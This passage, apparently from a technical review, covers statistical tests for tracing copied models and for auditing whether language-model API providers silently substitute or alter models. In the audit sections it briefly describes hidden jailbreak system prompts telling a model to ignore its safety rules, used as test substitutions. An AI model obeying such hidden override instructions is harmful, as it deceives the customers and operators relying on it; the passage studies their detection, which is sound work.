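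No threshold would fix this, because one loose enough to catch all four derived models would also flag three of the four independent ones. If an examiner instead ranked CodeLlama against the four independent models, two of them would be closer to Llama 2 than CodeLlama is. The p-value would be 3/5, and the examiner would miss a real descendant of Llama 2.

The weight tests classified all eight models correctly. For the derived models, two of the three tests gave p-values too small for the computer to represent. The third gave 0.01, the lowest possible with the number of permutations the researchers used. The weights therefore showed which models were derived, although this comparison of outputs didn't.

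Extra training explains part of the result. Llemma's developers trained it on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training, more than a third as many as Llama 2 received. "Independent" here also means only that the weights started from separate random values. Meta made both generations of Llama and may have trained them on much of the same data.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. At four points during training, the log divergence between the two models was between −11.81 and −11.03, lower each time than for any of Llama 2's four descendants. The comparison is rough because the models are different and these two had been trained on only 18 billion tokens by the end. Still, the result is consistent with the Pythia result described earlier, in which a model matched an independently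 trained model of the same design more often than it matched one of its own fine-tuned versions.

### How easy benchmarks flatter a method

In December 2024, Godinot and colleagues asked whether complicated methods for detecting stolen image classifiers were any better than their very simple test, mentioned earlier, which flags a suspect that repeats the reference's wrong answers. They call this test the Anna Karenina heuristic (AKH), after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

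They proved a limit on false accusations for a single photograph. If the reference's accuracy is a, the suspect's is b, and the two models disagree on a share d of all photographs, the chance that the test clears a different model is at least

(d − (1 − b)) / (1 − a).

Suppose the reference model classifies 90% of photographs correctly, the suspect classifies 92% correctly, and the two disagree on 12%. The test then clears the suspect at least 0.04/0.10, or 40%, of the time, whereas a randomly chosen photograph would clear it only 12% of the time. If the two models disagree on just 8% of photographs, the 40% minimum falls to zero. The guarantee is therefore weakest for an independently trained model that makes many of the same mistakes as the reference, which is the kind most likely to be mistaken for a copy.

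Godinot and colleagues compared AKH with four published methods and a test that uses random photographs. They used two existing benchmarks, ModelReuse and SACBench. Each contains stolen pairs, in which one model was made by copying or imitating the other, and innocent pairs of unrelated models. The table shows the share of stolen pairs that each method found with 100 queries while wrongly flagging 5% of innocent pairs.

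| Method | Fine-tuned | Pruned | Trained on the reference's probabilities | Trained on its labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 100% | 94% | 64% | 12% |
| ModelDiff | 100% | 94% | 59% | 14% |
| SAC | 100% | 92% | 81% | 59% |
| Zest | 100% | 86% | 74% | 38% |
| Random photographs | 100% | 71% | 46% | 7% |
| AKH | 100% | 91% | 78% | 46% |

AKH did about as well as the best published methods, and better on one dataset in ModelReuse. But even testing models on random photographs was enough to detect every fine-tuned copy, so the benchmark is little help in choosing between methods.

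The choice of independently trained models matters just as much, because researchers use them to set the threshold. Suppose copies of the leaf classifier repeat 60% to 100% of its mistakes, while models trained on unrelated photographs repeat 10% to 20%. A threshold of 40% makes no errors. Now suppose the independent models are other companies' wheat classifiers, which repeat 30% to 65% of the mistakes. The same threshold would mistake many of them for copies. Raising it above 65% would prevent these false matches but miss some of the copies.

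Godinot and colleagues found that stolen and innocent pairs are well separated in SACBench, where the models don't vary much, but overlap heavily in ModelReuse. SAC, a method introduced together with SACBench, did especially well on that benchmark, and Godinot and colleagues concluded that the benchmark's pairs suited the method.

Using more queries didn't solve the problem either. Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and ModelDiff and SAC got worse between 100 and 400. Changing the photographs did help IPGuard, which normally starts from ordinary ones and alters them. Its detection rate rose by ten percentage points when it started from photographs the reference model had misclassified.

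### Accusers who choose the inputs

The accuser in an ownership dispute can cheat, although most research on ownership tests considers only cheating by the suspect. *FIT-Print* describes a false claim in which a developer picks inputs that every good model classifies very easily. The models all give nearly the same confident answer, so a test that only measures how close two outputs are reports a match. In the leaf dispute, the firm could submit a hundred sharp photographs of obviously rusty leaves and report that the rival's scores were almost identical to its own.

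Registering the test inputs with a neutral party in advance doesn't prevent false accusations. The accuser can register easy inputs before the accused model exists, and those inputs will probably produce a match with that model too.

The researchers made such inputs for three published methods and measured the distance between the reference and an independent model. The smaller the distance, the more the independent model looks like a copy.

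| Method and dataset | Independent model, normal inputs | Independent model, easy inputs | Average for real copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

The trick made the independent model look closer than the average real copy in three of the six cases, although *FIT-Print* describes all three methods as vulnerable. With Zest, the independent model moved much closer but was still 20% to 36% further away than the average copy, so whether it would be mistaken for a copy depends on the threshold. With SAC, the trick changed almost nothing, and on the dog photographs SAC barely distinguished the independent model from a copy even without it.

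*FIT-Print* responds by giving the test a fixed target. The developer chooses a sequence of 1s and −1s and adjusts the test images slightly until the reference's outputs produce that sequence. An examiner then checks whether the suspect's outputs produce it too. Agreement with the reference on easy images no longer counts as evidence of copying, because the suspect has to match the chosen sequence.

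Suppose the target has 64 values and the examiner requires at least 48 to match. An independent model whose values were as random as coin tosses would be mistaken for a copy about once in 26,000 attempts. Real models aren't that random, and an accuser who could choose any target might look for one that many models produce. Having a neutral party pick the target at random would be safer. In the paper's experiments, the method flagged every reused model and no independent ones, and every attempted false claim failed. The standard version needs the suspect model's logits, which many services don't return.

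Ranking the suspect among control models also protects against false accusations based on easy inputs. If every good model gives the same answers, the controls will match the reference as closely as the suspect does, and the p-value will be high. But an accuser who can query all the models in advance could keep only the inputs on which the suspect happens to agree with the reference and the controls don't. To prevent this, someone other than the accuser should choose both the inputs and the controls.

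### What a clean record on 20 controls proves

Suppose an examiner tries a test on 20 models known to be independent, and it clears all of them. If the true false-positive rate is r, the chance of this result is

(1 − r)²⁰.

A test with a false-positive rate of 5% has a 36% chance of flagging none of 20 independently trained models. That chance doesn't fall to 5% until the false-positive rate reaches 13.9%. If the test flags none of the 20, the examiner can therefore say only, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 14%. If it wrongly flags one, the limit is about 22%.

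| Independent models tested, with no false positives | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The earlier limit of 13% for DeepCore comes from the same calculation, which is valid only if the controls are independent draws from the models an honest rival might build. The 418 unrelated pairs in *TokenPrint* come from 32 models, so they provide much less evidence than 418 independent trials would. For dataset inference, even 2,995 controls trained like the original honest model would have provided little evidence about rival models trained on similar photographs.

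### Screening a thousand models

In the earlier example of an owner screening 100,000 models, most accusations were false because copying was rare. The same happens with far fewer models when the test is less accurate. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 models, five of which are derived from its own, using a test that detects 90% of derived models and wrongly flags 5% of independent ones. On average, the test will flag 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 derived models and 995 × 0.05, or about 50, independent ones, so only about 8% of the accusations will be correct.

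| False-positive rate | Innocent models accused | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 8% |
| 1% | 10 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 82% |

To show that the test mistakes at most 0.1% of independently trained models for copies, the owner would need to run it on almost 3,000 suitable controls without a single false match, and few owners could find that many.

A positive result is more conclusive when the owner already has a reason to suspect one particular company. A positive result from this test multiplies the odds of copying by 0.90/0.05, or 18. In the screening example, the odds start at 5 to 995 and rise to about 1 to 11. The odds would start at even if other evidence, such as the rival having hired an engineer with access to the files, had already made copying as likely as not. The same result would then raise them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

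Yang and colleagues, who developed LiteGuard, recommend treating a match as a reason to investigate. They warn that a false accusation can lead to needless legal proceedings and damage reputations. A stricter threshold makes false accusations less likely but misses more copies, so they suggest following up a match with new queries, other kinds of evidence and, if necessary, a neutral third party.

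A second test can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Running the 54 flagged models through another test with the same error rates would leave about four derived models and two or three independently trained ones. But if similar training data can trigger both tests, the second will probably flag most of the same independently trained models again. The owner would do better to follow up with a test in which shared data can't cause a false match, such as one based on the order of the training data or, if a court can compel access, a comparison of the weights.

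## Audits of deployed language-model services

Customers of language-model services sometimes want to check that a provider is running the model it advertises and not a cheaper substitute. Their question is narrower than that of a model owner, who wants to know whether a model was derived from their own. Customers need an identity test, which should reject even a fine-tuned version of the advertised model. In their 2025 work on auditing these services, Zhu and colleagues describe tracing a model's origin as the opposite goal, because a tracing method should give the same result after fine-tuning.

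Owners can still learn from these audits. Zhu and colleagues measured how well a KS test works on language models, and other researchers measured how much a service's scores vary when the model hasn't changed.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin treated the customer's problem as comparing a sample of text from the service with one from the reference model, and used MMD to do so. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), they audited Llama endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) and found that a third deviated from the original weights.

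### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues' test needs only one response from the service for each prompt:

1. Choose 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, so that the provider can't easily recognise the audit.
2. Send each prompt to the service once, and generate 100 responses to it with the reference model. The researchers used a temperature of 0.5 and stopped each response after 30 tokens.
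3. Score every response with the reference model. At each position, rank all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and find the rank of the token in the response. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
4. For each prompt, calculate the percentile of the service's response among the reference's responses, r = (a + U × b)/100. Here a is the number of reference responses with a lower score, b is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1.
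5. Use the Cramér–von Mises test to check whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the p-value is below 0.05, conclude that the models differ.

For example, if the four tokens in a response have ranks 1, 1, 2 and 5, its score is (0 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.61)/4, or 0.58. If 83 of 100 reference responses score lower and four score the same, its percentile is between 0.83 and 0.87. Of the five scores the researchers compared, including the response's log-likelihood, the log-rank score separated models best.

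Their KS baseline uses the same responses and log-rank scores but ignores which prompt each score came from. It puts the service's 100 scores in one list and the reference's 10,000 in another, then applies the ordinary two-sample KS test.

The researchers simulated a provider that swaps models only some of the time by varying the share of responses that came from the substitute, from none to all. The table gives each test's power averaged over that range. The models date from 2024, so the comparison between tests matters more than the exact figures.

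| Substitute | Rank test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Original model with a hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 | 0.854–0.873 |

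A test that rejected at random 5% of the time would score 0.05, so none of the three tests could reliably detect 8-bit quantisation. Hidden prompts with instructions to ignore the model's safety rules were much easier to detect, even though the weights had not changed.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on 500 examples of harmless or harmful instructions. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through the examples, and it had higher average power than the other two tests in every fine-tuning setup. In comparisons among five models, it also did best when one model completely replaced another.

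They then tested live services against a copy of each model running on their own hardware. As a check, they ran the same models on a different type of GPU, where a good test should reject about 5% of the time.

| Model and where it ran | Rank test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, different GPU | 9.4% | 14.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral, different GPU | 5.8% | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, different GPU | 6.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
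| Llama, Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama, Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Gemma, Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% | 0.8% |
| Mistral, Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% | 0.0% |

Both Llama services differed from the reference under both the rank test and MMD. The two tests gave different results for Mistral on Hugging Face, apparently because that service left out the space at the start of each response. MMD compared the texts character by character, so the missing space shifted every later character. When the researchers restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21.1%.

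The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test rejected the null hypothesis 8% to 14% of the time when only the GPU was different, so some of its apparent power may come from a higher false-alarm rate.

### Why the KS baseline did worse

Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the KS test did poorly, but the reason may be its threshold, which was far too high. In the rows for different GPUs, the test should have rejected about 5% of the time and almost never did.

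The likely cause is the same as with the shared leaf photographs. Some prompts lead to higher scores than others, whichever model answers. Every prompt contributes one score to the service's list and 100 to the reference's, so each prompt makes up the same share of both lists. The standard threshold, about 0.137 for lists of 100 and 10,000 scores, allows for chance differences in the mix of easy and hard prompts, which can't occur here. If each prompt always produced the same score, two identical models would have D = 0 every time.

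The rank test avoids this problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt. An examiner who prefers KS could apply it to the percentiles instead of the raw scores, which should bring its false-alarm rate close to 5%. The poor calibration hardly matters for large changes. KS almost matched the rank test on jailbreak prompts and did better than MMD.

None of these tests easily detects a provider that substitutes another model only occasionally. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts needed grows as the inverse square of the difference between the distribution of the percentiles and a uniform one. If a provider swaps models for a tenth of requests instead of all of them, the difference shrinks tenfold and detecting the swap takes roughly 100 times as many prompts.

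### Identical requests, different scores

A service can return different outputs for the same request even if the operator has changed nothing. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports that, in 4,104 experiments with eight models, commercial services reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time at a temperature of zero and with fixed random seeds, compared with 95.6% for models that the researchers ran themselves. The differences can also affect the quality of answers. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that the accuracy of five hosted models varied by up to 15% over ten runs of the same tasks.

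Rounding is one reason the same request can return different confidence scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains that the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 and then adding another 0.004 gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01. A busy server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs.

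Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks. The log probability of each possible next token fluctuated around a steady average.

Operators can remove some of this variation. Willison (2025) describes code from the AI company Thinking Machines that makes a Qwen model return the same output every time, but an examiner can't make the operator of a suspect service use it.

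### Log-probability tracking

Because the scores fluctuate around an average, Chauvin and colleagues compare averages. Their method can compare two services, or one service at two different times:

1. Send "x" to each service N times, asking for one token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
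3. Average each token's log probability over the N responses from each service, giving aᵢ for one service and bᵢ for the other.
4. Calculate S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| over the n tokens that appeared on any list.
5. Get a p-value for S from an ordinary permutation test on the pooled 2N responses.

Pooling is acceptable here because every response answers the same prompt, so there are no pairs to break up. But the researchers' p-value formula doesn't count the observed arrangement, so it can give zero, the error Phipson and Smyth warned about.

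The researchers tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five open models, which they made by fine-tuning the models, removing some of their weights or adding random noise to the weights. Each test compared ten responses from the altered model with ten from the original. The AUC, here the chance that an altered model shows a larger difference than an unaltered one, was 0.915 for log-probability tracking, 0.878 for a comparison of accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the MMD test. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap, so the difference between their AUCs is uncertain. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a service every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $146 with MMD and $332 with the algebra questions.

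The smallest change the method detected was a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It could also reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra test needed about 6% to be removed and MMD needed half. Changes from LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, were harder to detect. In one small Qwen model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

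Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

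Without confirmation, the count depends on the researchers' threshold, which was strict. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so live monitoring probably missed many changes that the method could detect in the laboratory.

### Prompts that produce near-ties

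Log-probability tracking works only if the service returns log probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only output tokens, and far fewer of them than earlier text-based methods.

It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. Suppose two logits are equal, and a small change to the model then lowers one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split between the two tokens barely moves from 50:50. At 0.01 it becomes 73:27, and at 0.001 the model chooses the higher token 99.995% of the time. With only two likely tokens, the researchers' measure of how easy a change is to detect simplifies to

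p(1 − p) × (Δ/T)²,

where p is one token's probability, Δ is the change in the gap between the logits, and T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is 1/4 and the measure grows without limit as T falls. If they aren't tied, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the change becomes undetectable.

The examiner sends many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The examiner then records 50 responses to each of five of these prompts, and collects three more from each prompt at every later check. The test statistic is the total variation distance between the old and new responses, averaged over the prompts. One prompt is not enough, because if two tokens are tied, three responses from an unchanged model will all be the same a quarter of the time.

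On altered versions of nine open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that used only text had an AUC of 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 at $67 a year. When the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning, the new method's AUC was 0.87.

The researchers found near-tied prompts on 78% of 131 live endpoints. They monitored a separate set of 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes, which redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

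Endpoints serving the same model tended to share near-tied prompts, while those serving different models almost never shared more than would be expected by chance. Shared near-ties might therefore help an owner recognise an exact copy, but they would probably be less useful for a fine-tuned copy because small changes to the weights break the ties.

### KS tests on features of text

Dima and colleagues applied the KS test to text rather than probabilities. They generated 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with each of five OpenAI models. For each text, they measured features such as the number of words, the emotional tone and how well GPT-2, an older language model, could predict it. OpenAI retired four of the five models in January 2024, so the detection rates are of historical interest.

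Comparing GPT-2's predictability scores for two halves of each model's texts, with 11,000 texts per half, gave a test statistic D between 0.008 and 0.015, below the rejection threshold of 0.018. Between different models, D was 0.18 to 0.52, and the test rejected the null hypothesis every time.

They also mixed texts from two models to find the smallest difference the test could detect. Word count, one of the simplest features, worked best. With 11,000 texts per sample, it detected a three-percentage-point difference in the mixture 97% of the time but never detected a two-point difference. With 22,000 texts, it detected the two-point difference 84% of the time.

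The KS test looks much better here than in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but the samples were also far larger. With a threshold of 0.018 instead of 0.137, the test can detect much smaller gaps. An owner would need thousands of responses from the suspect service to get the same sensitivity.

### Honest providers with different settings

Honest services differ not only through run-to-run variation but also because providers choose different temperatures, add system prompts and apply penalties that discourage repetition, often without documenting them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether the service's responses fit any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the model, instead of just one.

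They score each response by how surprising it is to the reference model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²,

where sₜ is minus the log probability of the token at position t, Hₜ is the average value of s expected at that position, and σₜ² is its variance. They choose one temperature for the whole batch that brings the total of the z-scores as close to zero as possible. This corrects for settings that make every response a little more or less surprising. They then count the responses with z above 3, because a different model should produce a few very surprising responses even after this correction. The threshold for the count is the highest 95th percentile among the legitimate configurations.

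Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. With 200 requests, 10% of which went to a closely related model, their test's power ranged from 33% to 100% in the four main settings. When they set the thresholds for the rank test and MMD from the same legitimate configurations, neither test had any power in the two settings tried. They had to adapt both tests and were proposing a competing one, but the result still suggests that earlier audits were sensitive partly because they treated one configuration as the only honest one.

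Leaving a realistic configuration out of the legitimate settings can cause false accusations. When repetition penalties were left out, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits.

### Measuring the reference's own variation

An examiner in a copying dispute also needs to know how much the reference model's scores vary from one run to the next before interpreting a difference between those scores and the suspect model's.

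Suppose a token's log probability varies across repeated requests to the reference model with a standard deviation of 0.05. The values from two requests to the same model will then differ by about 0.056 on average, so a difference of 0.06 between single requests to the reference and the suspect would not show that the models are different. If the examiner instead averages 24 requests to each model, the difference between the averages will have a standard deviation of 0.014 when the models are identical, and a difference of 0.06 would be more than four standard deviations from zero.

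The reference should run under conditions as close as possible to the suspect's, because a model on a lightly loaded laboratory machine may vary much less than one on a busy server. The examiner should also repeat requests to the suspect and the control models, whose outputs may vary more than the reference's. Alternating requests between the models helps in case a service changes during the audit. Chauvin and colleagues monitored log-probabilities and found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long audit has about a 7% chance of spanning a change.

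Run-to-run variation is probably small compared with the differences between most independently trained models, so it should rarely change which model ranks closest to the reference. It matters more when the examiner claims that two models are identical, or when the suspect is only slightly closer to the reference than the best control.

### What a difference reveals about origin

A service can differ from the reference without any change to the weights. Dima and colleagues added a hidden line to Llama 3's system prompt that described the model as very sad, along with an instruction to ignore that line. They compared 3,000 book reviews written with the line to 3,000 written without it. The line lowered the average sentiment score from 0.584 to 0.420, and the KS test gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. In the log-probability monitoring, one suspected change seems to have been to the tokenizer,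 because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

The strength of the evidence for a difference is a poor guide to a model's origin. Mei and colleagues' test flagged one endpoint in 99% of audits with long responses, although the endpoint was apparently serving the right Qwen model with an added system prompt. The test could also miss a real substitution. When an older Qwen release on the developer's own platform answered a quarter of 200 requests, the test flagged the service in 78% of audits with short responses at fixed settings, but in only 7% with long responses at the provider's default settings.

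If the suspect model's log probabilities match the reference model's on many varied prompts, to within the reference's own run-to-run variation, the match is hard to explain unless the two models have the same or nearly the same weights. Fine-tuning a copied model usually removes this match, so its absence is not evidence of independent training.

These audits also lack the control models that an owner needs. In *KBF* (2026), an audit based on the limits of a model's knowledge detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. Even if those tests were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. More importantly, each control test compared the reference model with itself. An owner needs to know how often a test distinguishes a fine-tuned copy from an independently trained model, but this audit is designed to reject both.
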